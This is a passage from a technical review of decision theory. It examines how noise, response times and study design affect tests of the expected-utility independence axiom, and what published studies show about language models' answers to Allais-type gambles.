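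The noisy person in the worked example fails the weak test at most prizes but always passes the strong one. Errors move C's share towards 50% but not past it, because multiplying a gap by r never changes its sign. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that noisy expected-utility maximizers pass the strong test under a wide range of noise models. The same reasoning applies to the common-consequence test, with B′ in place of B.

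Echenique and Tserenjigmid also question whether the noise in the worked example is compatible with expected utility. In one of their examples, a person never chooses $10 for sure over a 90% chance of $30, because the gap in expected utility is larger than any possible error. When both probabilities are multiplied by 0.25, the same person chooses the $10 option 21% of the time. They regard this as a violation of independence that the noise model introduces.

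They favour a model in which a person's utility function varies at random but the person applies it without error. Someone might have square-root utility 70% of the time and linear utility the other 30%. In Kahneman and Tversky's problem, this person chooses the safer option 70% of the time whether the choice is A or B, A or B′, or C or D. Under this model, even the weak test is fair. The test an experimenter should use therefore depends on where the randomness comes from, which the experimenter can't determine from one answer per person.

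The strong test shows a common-ratio effect in 41% of the 143 common-ratio designs that Blavatskyy and colleagues collected, and a reverse effect in 7%. In the data from the 2024 valuation study, which included paired choices, both rates are 10%.

Under the weak test, the common-ratio effect appears in far more of the earlier designs. Echenique and Tserenjigmid report it in 78% of designs in their introduction and 79% in their results, whereas Blavatskyy and colleagues found a standard effect in 59.4%. The higher figure includes all 113 designs in which A had a larger share than C, however small the gap. Blavatskyy and colleagues counted only the 85 designs in which the imbalance between the two violations was statistically significant in the usual direction. By chance alone, A would have the larger share in about half of all designs.

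The 41% also depends on a cutoff at 50%, so a design in which 51% of people chose A and 49% chose C would count as showing a strong common-ratio effect. Across the earlier designs, an average of 67% chose A and 48% chose C, so the typical design only just meets the cutoff. If designs that miss it by no more than sampling error also count, the figure rises to 51%.

The strong test can also mislead when people in a group differ. The group with shares of 67% and 33% fails it, although everyone in it has expected-utility preferences. Echenique and Tserenjigmid accept that group data are informative only if people have some preferences in common, but argue that a criterion loose enough to allow for every such mixture would hardly ever reject expected utility. They simulated choices under prospect theory, with settings that make people choose A about 60% of the time and C about 31%. The loose criterion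 rejected expected utility in 3 of 10,000 simulations, and the strong test did so in 9,727. But everyone in the simulation had the same preferences, which suits the strong test best.

An experimenter can avoid the problem of mixed groups by applying the strong test to one decision-maker at a time. This requires asking each question many times, which is tedious for people but easy with a language model.

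Echenique and Tserenjigmid point to the choice of prizes to explain why the strong test finds so much less in the 2024 data. They modeled a decision-maker who follows prospect theory without noise, using 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. The common-ratio reversal occurred in only 10.5% of them, and in all of those M was between 0.8 and 1.2 times the expected value of B. Outside that range, one option is usually so much better that scaling doesn't change the choice. Earlier experimenters mostly stayed within or close to the range, which raised their chance of finding the reversal.

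This explains why the effect becomes rarer when the prizes vary more, but not why the reverse effect is just as common in the 2024 data, since the simulated decision-maker never showed a reverse effect. The equal shares of the two effects suggest that some people in the data had reverse preferences, or that noise and differences between people moved some designs across the halfway line.

### Evidence from response times

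Alós-Ferrer and colleagues agree that earlier choice data couldn't separate preferences from noise, but they use response times instead of valuations. People tend to decide faster when they clearly prefer one option, so a faster choice is evidence of a stronger preference.

They use each person's repeated answers to one question, and infer a preference for C over D if, at every cut-off time, the person has chosen C within that time at least as often as D, and more often at some cut-off. If someone chooses C seven times and D four times, but all four D choices are fast and most of the C choices are slow, they draw no conclusion despite the majority for C. When the condition holds, C must have the higher utility in every model that fits the person's choices and response times, provided that the model's errors average zero and larger utility differences go with faster responses.

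The method identified a preference in 89% of cases. The table gives the percentage of people who preferred the riskier option, among those whose preferences it could identify in both choices:

| Problem | B or B′ over A | D over C |
|---|---|---|
| Common ratio, first set | 9% | 61% |
| Common ratio, second set | 12% | 65% |
| Common ratio, third set | 14% | 52% |
| Common consequence, first set | 37% | 52% |
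| Common consequence, second set | 33% | 31% |
| Common consequence, third set | 34% | 53% |

All three common-ratio problems and two of the three common-consequence problems show a significant effect in these preferences. This is strong evidence that noise alone doesn't produce either effect. The experiment had only three problems of each kind, so it doesn't establish how general the effects are.

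Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found a much larger common-ratio effect than common-consequence effect. Their common-ratio and common-consequence problems were not connected, but the examples in their paper are fairly similar, with p = 0.8 and r = 0.25 for common ratio and p = 0.75 and r = 0.2 for common consequence. The valuations in the connected experiment also show a larger common-ratio effect at p = 0.8 and r = 0.2. So preferences seem to explain at least part of the difference between the two effects near the classic numbers.

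The response times also raise a doubt about the sign test for valuations, which assumes symmetric errors. If errors in choices were symmetric, the response-time condition would always hold, apart from sampling error. It failed in about 10% of cases in this experiment and in 23% to 43% in three other datasets. With only 11 answers per person, some failures will occur by chance. Errors in valuations may also behave differently from errors in choices, so the failures are a reason for caution but don't refute the 2024 result.

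### Noise falls on different choices in the two tests

In the worked example, noise affects the choice between A and B′ exactly as much as the choice between C and D, but this doesn't seem to be true of real choices. McGranaghan and colleagues checked this in the connected experiment by looking at how the net effects changed as the high prize moved away from a person's indifference values. Lowering the high prize should increase the apparent effect if the choice between C and D is noisier, and reduce it if the choice between A and B′ is noisier.

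Noise had the most influence on the choice between A and B′, which appears in the common-consequence problems, and the least on the choice between A and B, which appears in the common-ratio problems. The choice between C and D, which appears in both, fell in between. This ordering fits neither the additive noise in the worked example nor a randomly varying utility function, which would affect all three choices equally. B′ may be harder to evaluate because it has three possible outcomes.

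Unequal noise can distort the comparison between the tests even when a person really has both preferences. Consider someone with indifference values of $36 for A against B, $34 for A against B′ and $30 for C against D. Suppose that their errors are normally distributed, with standard deviations of $5, $15 and $10 respectively:

| High prize | A over B | A over B′ | C over D | Net common-ratio effect | Net common-consequence effect |
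|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 99.9% | 82% | 84% | +16 | −2 |
| $33 | 73% | 53% | 38% | +34 | +14 |
| $45 | 4% | 23% | 7% | −3 | +16 |

At $20, the person seems to have only a common-ratio effect, and at $45 only a common-consequence effect. The strong test avoids both mistakes because the majority is on the same side in all three choices at each of those prizes. It detects both violations at $33 but misses them at any prize below $30 or above $36.

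In estimates from the connected experiment, lowering the high prize by $10 at p = 0.8 raises the net common-ratio effect by about 2.6 percentage points and lowers the net common-consequence effect by about 3.7. The difference between the effects therefore changes by about 6 points with no change in preferences, compared with an average difference of 16 points in the whole experiment. The common-consequence estimate is less certain, because the relationship is close to zero in the raw valuations and appears only after the researchers use repeated valuations to reduce measurement error.

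Unequal noise can also affect the valuations. If people are risk-averse and their errors are in utility, noise raises the average high prize they ask for, most of all in the noisiest comparison. If that comparison is A against B′, the bias increases the common-consequence shift and reduces the mixture shift. It therefore can't have produced the reverse common-consequence shifts and the liking for mixtures that the connected experiment found at low p, because it would weaken both.

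## Direct tests of independence in language models

Several groups have tested whether language models obey the independence axiom, but many of their questions lack the features that lead people to violate it. At least two studies gave a model both a common-ratio and a common-consequence problem. Others used only one of the two, or neither.

### An independence test with an obvious answer

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested language models on the four axioms that together imply expected utility: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. The models included versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, and were scored on the share of test cases in which they satisfied each axiom. Across model families and sizes, scores were consistently higher in reasoning mode. Tak and colleagues conclude that models not using reasoning mode often fail "even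 basic rationality requirements".

To test independence, they compare a model's preference between two lotteries with its preference after mixing both with a third. In the example they print, the mixed choice is:

- a 67% chance of $30 and a 33% chance of $10
- a 67% chance of $20 and a 33% chance of $10

Both mixed options include a 33% chance of $10. Without that shared part, the choice is between $30 for sure and $20 for sure. The first mixed option has the bigger top prize, so it is better on any reasonable view of risk.

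In the notation of the five lotteries, this is a common-ratio problem with p = 1 and r = 0.67, and with $10 in place of nothing. Because p is 1, the item can't detect any of the effects that the common-ratio test is meant to detect. In cumulative prospect theory, the thresholds for the two choices are w(p) and w(pr)/w(r), and both equal 1 when p is 1, whatever the weighting function. A preference for certainty makes no difference because both unmixed options are certain, and neither does an aversion to winning nothing, because every option pays at least $10. Someone with the median parameters from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study commits the typical violation in the classic common-ratio problem but would always pass this item.

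The prompt also includes the instruction "Your goal should be to maximize your monetary gain." Tak and colleagues added it to the continuity and independence tests because they needed to know in advance how the model ranked the unmixed lotteries. But a model that follows the instruction by comparing expected values will pass every independence test, even when neither option is obviously better. In Kahneman and Tversky's problem, it would compare expected values of $3,200 and $3,000, then $800 and $750, and choose the option with the higher value both times. A high score therefore shows that a model can follow the instruction and do the arithmetic, but it is weak evidence about how the model would choose without the instruction.

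Two of the reasoning traces that Tak and colleagues print suggest how a model could fail such an easy item. Asked to choose between $20 and $30, Qwen3-8B reasoned that "Indifferent" was probably the correct answer because it couldn't receive money, but then chose the $30. The researchers also steered models towards emotions such as fear, which lowered the axiom scores slightly. One model steered towards fear, choosing between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, couldn't work out whether to name the better option or the worse one. Neither question involves probabilities. If similar confusion explains the failures on the independence items, those failures have little to do with the Allais paradox.

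An earlier test had the same weakness. In *A Pilot Evaluation of ChatGPT and DALL-E 2 on Decision Making* (2023), the experimenters told ChatGPT that they preferred a watch to an egg. They then asked which of two bets to take. One offered a 50% chance of the watch and the other a 50% chance of the egg, and both offered a 50% chance of a computer. ChatGPT recommended the bet with the watch. The prompt had already stated the preference, so the model only had to apply it to the bets.

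*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests an axiom with a similar name, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option to the menu not change how a decision-maker ranks the first two. Of the six axioms tested, models did worst on this one, but failing it is not evidence about how they treat mixtures of lotteries. The same models uniformly respected stochastic dominance, favouring an option that was at least as good at every prize level. This is another reason to expect capable models to pass items like the $30 and $20 example.

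### Preference questions borrowed from prospect theory

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked 12 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families 16 questions and collected 100 answers per question from each model. On the six questions about preferences, the larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus mostly gave the human-like answer on four of the six, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku on three, and the older Claude 2 on one.

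None of the six questions is a common-ratio or common-consequence problem, so this trend doesn't show whether more capable models are more prone to the Allais paradox. The questions cover diminishing sensitivity to gains and losses, loss aversion, probability weighting, narrow framing, unknown probabilities, and impatience. The question on diminishing sensitivity, for instance, describes the same final amounts of money once as gains and once as losses. A model that answers the two versions differently is reacting to the description, so the question doesn't test independence.

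Of the six questions, the one on probability weighting is closest to the Allais problems. It is the only one about the mechanism that prospect theory uses to explain both Allais effects. Bini and colleagues took it from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper. It offers a choice between a 0.1% chance of $5,000 and $5 for sure, and then the same choice with losses. Most people gamble for the gain and accept the sure loss, as they would if they overweighted the 0.1%. None of the four largest models ever gave this pair of answers. By Bini and colleagues' classification, GPT-4 answered rationally 92% of the time and Llama 3 70B 28% of the time, while Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always gave a pair that was neither rational nor human-like.

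Bini and colleagues also define "rational" more narrowly than the axioms require. In their question on diminishing sensitivity, they class a model as rational only if it chooses the cautious option in both versions. A model that chose the gamble in both would be classed as "other", although an expected-utility maximiser who likes risk would make the same choices.

Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the biases. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers to preference questions by 4.3%. For the three questions about prospect theory, they added a summary of the 1979 paper and a warning against the mistakes it describes, which reduced rational answers by about 29% and increased human-like ones by about 20%. Giving a model information about the Allais paradox therefore doesn't necessarily prevent it from making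 the same choices.

### Checking axioms without an answer key

Tak and colleagues had to instruct the model to maximise money because their independence test required knowing its ranking beforehand. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes a way to avoid this requirement, using theorems which state that a set of choices satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective explains all of them. A researcher can then generate choice problems, collect a model's answers and check whether any objective fits them, without having to decide which answers are correct.

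Andrews works through three such theorems. De Finetti's theorem is about stated probabilities, which are coherent exactly when no combination of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. Afriat's theorem is about purchases at changing prices, and gives the condition under which some utility function explains them all. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 out of 1 on a measure of this second kind of consistency. That score isn't evidence of independence, because someone with Gul's disappointment aversion also maximises a fixed function, and so could pass Afriat's test and still fail both Allais tests.

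The third theorem, by Echenique and Saito, does test expected utility. The model divides a budget among securities that each pay out in a different state of the world. Suppose that one security pays if it rains and the other if it stays dry:

| | Price of rain security | Price of dry security | The model buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | $2 | $1 | more of the rain security |
| Second choice | $1 | $1 | more of the dry security |

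An expected-utility maximiser who dislikes risk would buy more of the rain security than the dry one when it costs twice as much only if they believed rain was at least twice as likely as dry weather. They would buy more of the dry security at equal prices only if they believed dry weather was at least as likely as rain. No single belief fits both choices, whatever their utility function. The general condition extends this to longer chains of choices, arranged so that the unknown beliefs cancel out.

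If a model passes this check, no other test of the same answers could show a violation of the theory. But this applies only to those answers, so a model could pass on securities and fail when an option is certain. A failure is also hard to interpret, because the theorem combines independence with stable beliefs and risk aversion. The weather example fails because of the beliefs. The method can therefore establish whether expected utility fits a model's choices as a whole, but it can't replace the two Allais tests, which are designed to detect particular failures.

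Andrews's advice to assign the model a fixed role for each batch of questions applies to those tests too. He sees no obvious reason why the model's answers as a weather forecaster should agree with its answers in another role.

He also summarises a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues, who found that larger models largely satisfy the expected utility axioms. This is more encouraging than Tak and colleagues' results for models without reasoning mode. But these larger models could still commit Allais violations, which depend on a few regions of the probability scale. With Tversky and Kahneman's median weighting function, a 30% chance gets a weight of 0.32 and a 40% chance gets 0.37, so a decision-maker who commits the typical violations can still value many ordinary lotteries at close to their expected utility. The distortion is much larger near certainty, where a 99% chance gets a weight of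 only 0.91.

### GPT-3's answers to both tests

At least four studies have tested language models on Allais problems themselves. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) was one of the first and has the most detailed results. Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 pairs of questions from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, including one common-consequence problem and two common-ratio problems. For each question, they recorded the model's probability of choosing the riskier option, and they balanced the order of the options.

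| Problem | First choice | Second choice | Probability of taking the risk | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common consequence | $2,400 for sure, or 33%: $2,500 and 66%: $2,400 | 34%: $2,400, or 33%: $2,500 | 20.5% → 38.6% | +18 points |
| Common ratio | $3,000 for sure, or 80%: $4,000 | 25%: $3,000, or 20%: $4,000 | 28.0% → 22.3% | −6 points |
| Common ratio, no sure option | 90%: $3,000, or 45%: $6,000 | 0.2%: $3,000, or 0.1%: $6,000 | 6.0% → 49.3% | +43 points |

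Binz and Schulz report that GPT-3, like people, showed a certainty effect, favouring guaranteed outcomes even when their expected value was slightly lower. The table only partly supports this. The common-consequence problem shows the standard effect, but the best-known common-ratio problem, which also has a sure option, shows a small reverse effect. The largest effect comes from the pair without a sure option.

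In the last problem, the second choice divides both probabilities by 450, so the gap in expected utility almost disappears. Under the previous section's model of random choice, a noisy expected-utility maximiser who took the risk 6.0% of the time in the first choice would take it 49.8% of the time in the second. GPT-3 took it 49.3% of the time, so noise alone would produce the 43-point effect.

Noise doesn't explain the other two results. In the classic common-ratio problem, the same calculation predicts that the probability of taking the risk would rise from 28% to 44%, but it fell to 22%. In the common-consequence problem, the gap is the same in both choices, so the probability shouldn't change, but it almost doubled.

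GPT-3 also passes Echenique and Tserenjigmid's strong test on all three problems, because it was more likely to take the safer option in every choice (though only slightly in the last). In Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem, where people typically switch to the gamble, GPT-3 preferred the $3,000 option in both choices.

In another question from the same set, Binz and Schulz described the second choice of the classic common-ratio problem as a two-stage game. The game has a 75% chance of ending at the first stage, and the player must choose in advance between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000 at the second stage. The final probabilities are the same as in the one-stage version, but GPT-3's probability of choosing the $4,000 option rose from 22% to 67%. A compound format usually made people more consistent in the human experiments, but it made GPT-3 less consistent, because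 the model now preferred the gamble here and the sure amount in the original first choice.

This 45-point change is larger than any effect in the table. Binz and Schulz found the same fragility elsewhere. For example, GPT-3 answered a well-known logic puzzle correctly but got it wrong when they changed the order of the cards. They also warn that the model had probably seen many of the famous problems in its training data. Because each problem had only one wording, the 18-point common-consequence effect could be a reaction to that wording.

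### Later GPT models

*A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* tested text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, on the Allais paradox. People typically become more willing to take a risk in the second choice, but the model became more cautious, so it violated independence in the opposite direction. This result is also the opposite of the common-consequence effect found in GPT-3, although the two studies used different questions.

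*Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines* tested GPT-4 on Allais problems for both the common-consequence effect and the common-ratio effect, and the model showed neither effect. It failed on the Ellsberg paradox, in which people prefer bets with known probabilities to bets with unknown ones. Giving GPT-4 general principles of rational choice corrected this failure. Bini and colleagues had less success with more detailed advice, though they were trying to correct different biases.

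Expected utility requires a pass on both tests, but a pass can have other causes. A decision-maker with the median prospect theory parameters passes Allais's problem with its original prizes but fails Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem. Passing the common-ratio problem is therefore better evidence that a model doesn't distort probabilities than passing Allais's.

In a preprint, Puutio and Do found many more violations, with models violating independence 36% of the time on average. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, a model they call GPT-Mini, and DeepSeek on independence, consistency over time, framing, and cooperation in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, using 1,600 completions in total. In the abstract, they call the independence questions "Allais-type lotteries", a term that covers both common-ratio and common-consequence problems, so the 36% can't be assigned to either test.

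Puutio and Do describe their results as close to those from human laboratories. A similar violation rate isn't enough to establish this, because the human effects consist of more violations in one direction than the other. Suppose a model chooses the safer option 76% of the time in both choices, and its answers are statistically independent. It would violate the axiom in 36% of pairs, half of them in each direction, even if its preferences didn't change. A model that answers at random would violate it in 50% of pairs.

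They also conclude that such irrationality emerges from training models to predict the next word. The audit can't show this, since all four models were trained this way and there was no differently trained model to compare them with. GPT-4's success on both Allais problems also counts against a simple version of the claim.

### Reasoning models and expected payoffs

Newer models with a reasoning mode often choose as if they were calculating expected values. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on three pairs of gambles, altered from classic problems so that models would be less likely to recognise them. They varied the order, framing and format of the gambles, and asked each version ten times.

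The models formed two clusters. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are reasoning models, made choices that correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent who always takes the higher expected payoff. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlations were below 0.5. For the human participants, the correlation was only 0.14, partly because Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected utility. Neither group of models closely resembled people, and the highest correlation between a leading model and the human participants was 0.42.

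Among the open models, the difference seems to come from training in mathematical reasoning. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct falls in the conversational cluster, while the version trained for mathematics falls in the reasoning cluster.

Tak and colleagues found similar behaviour in Qwen3-4B without instructing it to maximise money. They offered the model a choice between a sure amount and a gamble whose chance of winning ranged from 30% to 70%. In reasoning mode, the model switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble when the gamble's expected value became higher.

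A model that always chooses the higher expected payoff passes both Allais tests at every p and r. These results therefore suggest that reasoning models would show neither effect, or only small ones. But this prediction comes from other tasks. Ge and colleagues didn't design their gambles to test independence. In Tak and colleagues' task, every choice included a sure amount, so none was a scaled-down version of another, and the chances of winning stayed well away from 0 and 1, where people's distortions are strongest. The models may also behave differently when an option guarantees a million dollars.

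The predictions for conversational models are less clear, because Ge and colleagues found that the order of the options strongly influenced these models. Order effects can easily look like violations of independence. A model that always picks the first option will pass every test if the safer option always comes first, but fail every test if the experimenter swaps the order in the second choice.

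### Whether the models share the human asymmetry

In people, the common-ratio effect is larger on average than the common-consequence effect and persists over a wider range of designs. The published results for models don't show this pattern:

| Model | Common-ratio test | Common-consequence test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | slight reverse effect at the classic numbers; large standard effect at tiny probabilities, as noise would predict | standard effect |
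| text-davinci-003 | no result | reverse violation |
| GPT-4 | pass | pass |

If anything, GPT-3 shows the opposite asymmetry at the classic numbers, with an effect of +18 points on the common-consequence test and −6 on the common-ratio test. But the two problems use different parameters. The common-consequence problem has p = 0.97, r = 0.34 and prizes $100 apart, while the common-ratio problem has p = 0.8, r = 0.25 and prizes $1,000 apart. Any of these differences could have produced the gap between the two effects, and so could the wording.

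GPT-4 passed both tests, so its results show no asymmetry between them, but a few classic problems are a poor way to look for one. In the connected experiment with people, the two tests diverged most at low values of p and r, far from those in the classic problems. The same could be true of a language model.

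## Indirect evidence from models' valuations of gambles

Few researchers have given language models the Allais problems, but several have asked models to price gambles or to choose one gamble from each of many pairs. If we know how a model values gambles, we can predict how it will answer both tests.

### From valuations to predicted answers

The simplest way is to compare certainty equivalents. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a decision-maker finds exactly as good as the gamble. The decision-maker should choose A over B if B's certainty equivalent is below M, and D over C if D's certainty equivalent is above C's.

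Researchers have rarely priced the exact lotteries that the tests need. The alternative is to fit a value function v and a weighting function w to the available answers, and then compare v(M)/v(H) with the three thresholds from cumulative prospect theory. This inference relies on several assumptions:

- The model chooses in line with its prices. People often don't, as the reversals in Bruhin and colleagues' experiment showed.
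- The fitted curve is right at probabilities that nobody tested. Allais's problem depends on the difference between 99% and 100%.
- The formula works for B′, which has three possible outcomes, although most of the studies used gambles with two.
- The model values gambles in the same way when the prompt changes.

### An expected-value maximiser passes both tests

Several of the models below price gambles at or near their expected value. A model that always takes the higher expected value would see the classic problems like this:

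| | Kahneman and Tversky's numbers | Allais's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A | $3,000 | $1 million |
| B | $3,200 | about $4.5 million |
| B′ | $3,050 | $1.39 million |
| C | $750 | $110,000 |
| D | $800 | $500,000 |
| High prize that would make it indifferent | $3,750 | $1.1 million |

A model that values gambles at their expected value takes the riskier option every time, so it passes both tests. But neither problem tests it where it is indifferent between the options. Kahneman and Tversky's high prize is 7% larger than the prize that would make it indifferent, and Allais's is about four and a half times as large.

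This makes Allais's problem a very insensitive test for such a model. A model that values money linearly but distorts probabilities according to the 1992 weighting function passes Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem only if γ is between about 0.84 and 1.23. It passes Allais's common-consequence problem at any γ from about 0.29 to well above 1, a range that includes the human median of 0.61.

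### Prices and choices close to expected value

The clearest case is the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) reports its certainty equivalents for the 56 gambles that Tversky and Kahneman gave their students in 1992. The model was told to think step by step and give the smallest amount it would accept instead of each gamble. Over 15 runs, its median answer equalled the expected value for 54 of the 56 gambles. Among the 28 gambles with gains, the only exception was a median answer of $54 for a gamble with an expected value of $55.

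Some of these gambles happen to form common-ratio problems, so we can compare their values without fitting a curve. Here is one with p = 0.5 and r = 0.1:

| | Lottery | Students' median value | GPT-4o's median value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 for sure | $50 | $50 |
| B | 50%: $100 | $36 | $50 |
| C | 10%: $50 | $9 | $5 |
| D | 5%: $100 | $14 | $5 |

The students' values imply the typical violation, A and then D. GPT-4o's values imply indifference in both choices, so its common-ratio shift is zero. If the high prize is $200 and p is 0.1, the students' values again imply A and then D, because they valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10. GPT-4o valued it at $2, which implies A and then C, a pass. (The students' medians may not describe any single student.)

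This is good evidence that GPT-4o had no common-ratio preference when pricing gambles under this prompt. It is weaker evidence about the common-consequence test, because none of the 56 gambles has three outcomes. The instruction to think step by step also makes the model more likely to calculate an expected value, which it might not do in a quick choice. The model can't have produced this result by recalling the published human answers, because those answers are different.

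In the same study, GPT-4o was prompted to adopt various personalities. Higher "openness" correlated with a straighter value function for gains (0.63). A change in the value function alone can move a model from choosing the safer option in both of a test's choices to choosing the riskier option in both, but it can't cause a violation of the independence axiom.

For Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, Tak and colleagues estimated a weighting curve from choices instead of prices. They used a function proposed by Prelec,

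w(q) = exp[−β(−ln q)^α]

which is a straight line when α and β are both 1. In reasoning mode, the fitted curve was close to that line, and the value function was almost linear too. This predicts the riskier option in every classic choice.

The prediction is strongest for the choice between A and B. Tak and colleagues offered gambles with an expected value 5% to 15% above or below a sure amount, and in Kahneman and Tversky's problem the expected value of B is 6.7% above the sure amount in A. A model strongly attracted to certainty would have been reluctant to take the slightly better gambles. But predicting the second choice, which involves probabilities of 20% and 25%, requires extrapolating the curve below 30%. If the model weighted 25% correctly but treated 20% as less than 18.75%, it would choose C and commit the reverse violation.

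Without reasoning mode, many of the models that Tak and colleagues tested barely responded to expected value. A model that ignored the odds completely would violate independence equally often in both directions, so it would show no net effect.

The curve also changed with the prompt. When the researchers told Qwen3 to pretend to be afraid, the curve became strongly convex, giving little weight even to high probabilities. A convex curve can give different results on the two tests, as w(q) = q² did earlier. If w(q) = q³ and the value function is linear, the model chooses the safer option in all three choices with Kahneman and Tversky's numbers. With Allais's numbers, it prefers B to A, A to B′ and D to C, so it passes the common-ratio test but commits the typical common-consequence violation.

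### A map of one model's preferences

To predict the choice between A and B′ without a formula, we need data on gambles with three outcomes. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) collected such data from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. The gambles paid $0, $50 or $100, with probabilities that covered the whole probability triangle.

The model chose between two random gambles, then between the one it chose and a new random gamble, and so on for 3,000 choices. Suppose every gamble has a fixed score, and the chance of choosing one is its score divided by the sum of the two scores. The chosen gambles then appear in proportion to their scores, and smoothing the record of chosen gambles gives a map of the model's preferences.

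An expected-utility maximiser's map should show straight, parallel indifference lines, even if it makes logistic errors, because the score still depends only on expected utility. Zhu and colleagues concluded that neither expected utility nor cumulative prospect theory captured the pattern they found.

If that is right, Gemma-2-9B violates independence somewhere in the triangle. But the researchers compared the maps by eye and drew the prospect theory map for only one set of parameters. They didn't report where preferences would reverse or in which direction, so the result doesn't predict a failure on either test in particular.

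The map is also least informative at the triangle's edges, where all the lotteries in the two tests except B′ lie. A random gamble nearly always gives all three prizes some chance, so the map's values at the edges come mostly from smoothing over nearby gambles. That smoothing would hide any special reaction to certainty.

Zhu and colleagues also asked the model how much it would pay for each of the same gambles. The resulting map was much coarser than the one from its choices, so this model's prices are a doubtful guide to its choices. This is a reason for caution about the GPT-4o results, which came only from prices.

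The smaller Gemma-2-2B took the gamble every time in four problems, including one where it chose an 80% chance of $4,000 over a sure $3,000. It also chose an 80% chance of losing $4,000 over a sure loss of $3,000, so it was not maximising expected value. If it always gambles, it will pass both tests without comparing the options.

### When the fitted curve contradicts the choices

Besides comparing choices, Ge and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the answers of the models and the human participants. The fits often predict that the reasoning models, whose choices were close to those of an expected-payoff maximiser, would fail at least one of the two tests.

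In their main fit, σ is the exponent of the value function and γ describes probability weighting. Both are 1 for an expected-value maximiser. The researchers showed gambles either with stated probabilities or as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The last column gives the answers that the parameters imply in Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem, using the 1992 weighting function (Prelec's, with β = 1, gives the same answers):

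| | σ | γ | Implied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, stated probabilities | 0.87 | 0.81 | A, D (typical violation) |
| GPT-5.1, past payoffs | 1.01 | 0.99 | B, D (pass) |
| People, stated probabilities | 0.87 | 0.79 | A, D (typical violation) |
| People, past payoffs | 0.98 | 0.92 | B, D (pass) |

When probabilities are stated, the parameters for GPT-5.1 also imply the typical violation on the connected common-consequence problem. But these parameters are almost the same as those for people, even though GPT-5.1's choices tracked expected value closely and people's choices hardly did.

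The comparison between formats is just as odd. When shown past payoffs, every leading model made choices that were further from expected value. The shift was slight for GPT-5.1, yet its σ and γ moved closer to 1.

This is probably because the experiment had only three basic pairs of gambles, so very different curves can produce the same choices. An alternative version of the model gave σ = 0.04 and γ = 0.13 for people who were told the probabilities, and fitted about equally well. Ge and colleagues warn against reading the parameters as precise estimates. The raw choices are better evidence, and they suggest that the reasoning models would pass.

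Neither the choices nor the parameters of conversational models support a firm prediction. These models showed order effects, and their responses also depended strongly on whether the gambles were presented with stated probabilities or past payoffs.

### Replacing numbers with words

A weighting curve is useful for prediction only if it stays the same when the question changes slightly. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, tested this by replacing probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely". They used 35 pairs of gambles from an earlier economics experiment and sampled each model's choice 256 times per pair. They told the open models not to reason.

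They fitted prospect theory to choices with numerical probabilities. To estimate what each probability phrase meant to a model, they had it choose between a numerical chance of $100 and a chance of $100 described by the phrase, and found the number at which it chose each equally often. They then put the phrases into the original gambles and fitted the theory again.

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 2024 model, and what they imply for Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem:

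| Where words replaced numbers | σ | γ | Implied answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.598 | 0.867 | A, C (pass) |
| Safer option, gains-only gambles | 0.569 | 0.778 | A, D (typical violation) |
| Safer option, all gambles | 0.564 | 0.812 | A, C (pass) |
| Riskier option, all gambles | 0.647 | 0.614 | A, D (typical violation) |
| Both options, all gambles | 0.607 | 0.664 | A, D (typical violation) |

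The implied answers to the connected common-consequence problem pass and fail in the same rows. The results in the first three rows are close. For example, in the second row, v(M)/v(H) is 0.849 and the threshold for choosing C is 0.853. The last two rows are clearer, but their fit is too poor to meet the researchers' own standard.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models change their preferences when the same uncertainty is expressed differently. But the phrases weren't always close matches for the percentages they replaced. For Qwen2.5-32B, "somewhat likely" and "almost certain" replaced 10% and 90%, but the model had treated them as 46% and 97.5%. The researchers rescaled each pair to add up to 100%, which turned these values into 32% and 68%, and used the rescaled values in the new fits. The gambles were still different from the originals, so some of the change in the parameters may come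 from the different probabilities.

### Where the studies conflict

Newer models seem to distort probabilities less, but the difference could come from the models, the studies' methods or both. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* contrasts its GPT-4o results with a 2024 study by Ross, Kim and Lo, who found that GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo gave too little weight to low probabilities and too much to high ones. This is the opposite of the human pattern. In the 1992 function it corresponds to a γ above 1, which implies a reverse common-ratio preference at every p and r. Ross and colleagues had the models accept or reject lists of sure amounts, while the GPT-4o study asked for the amount directly.

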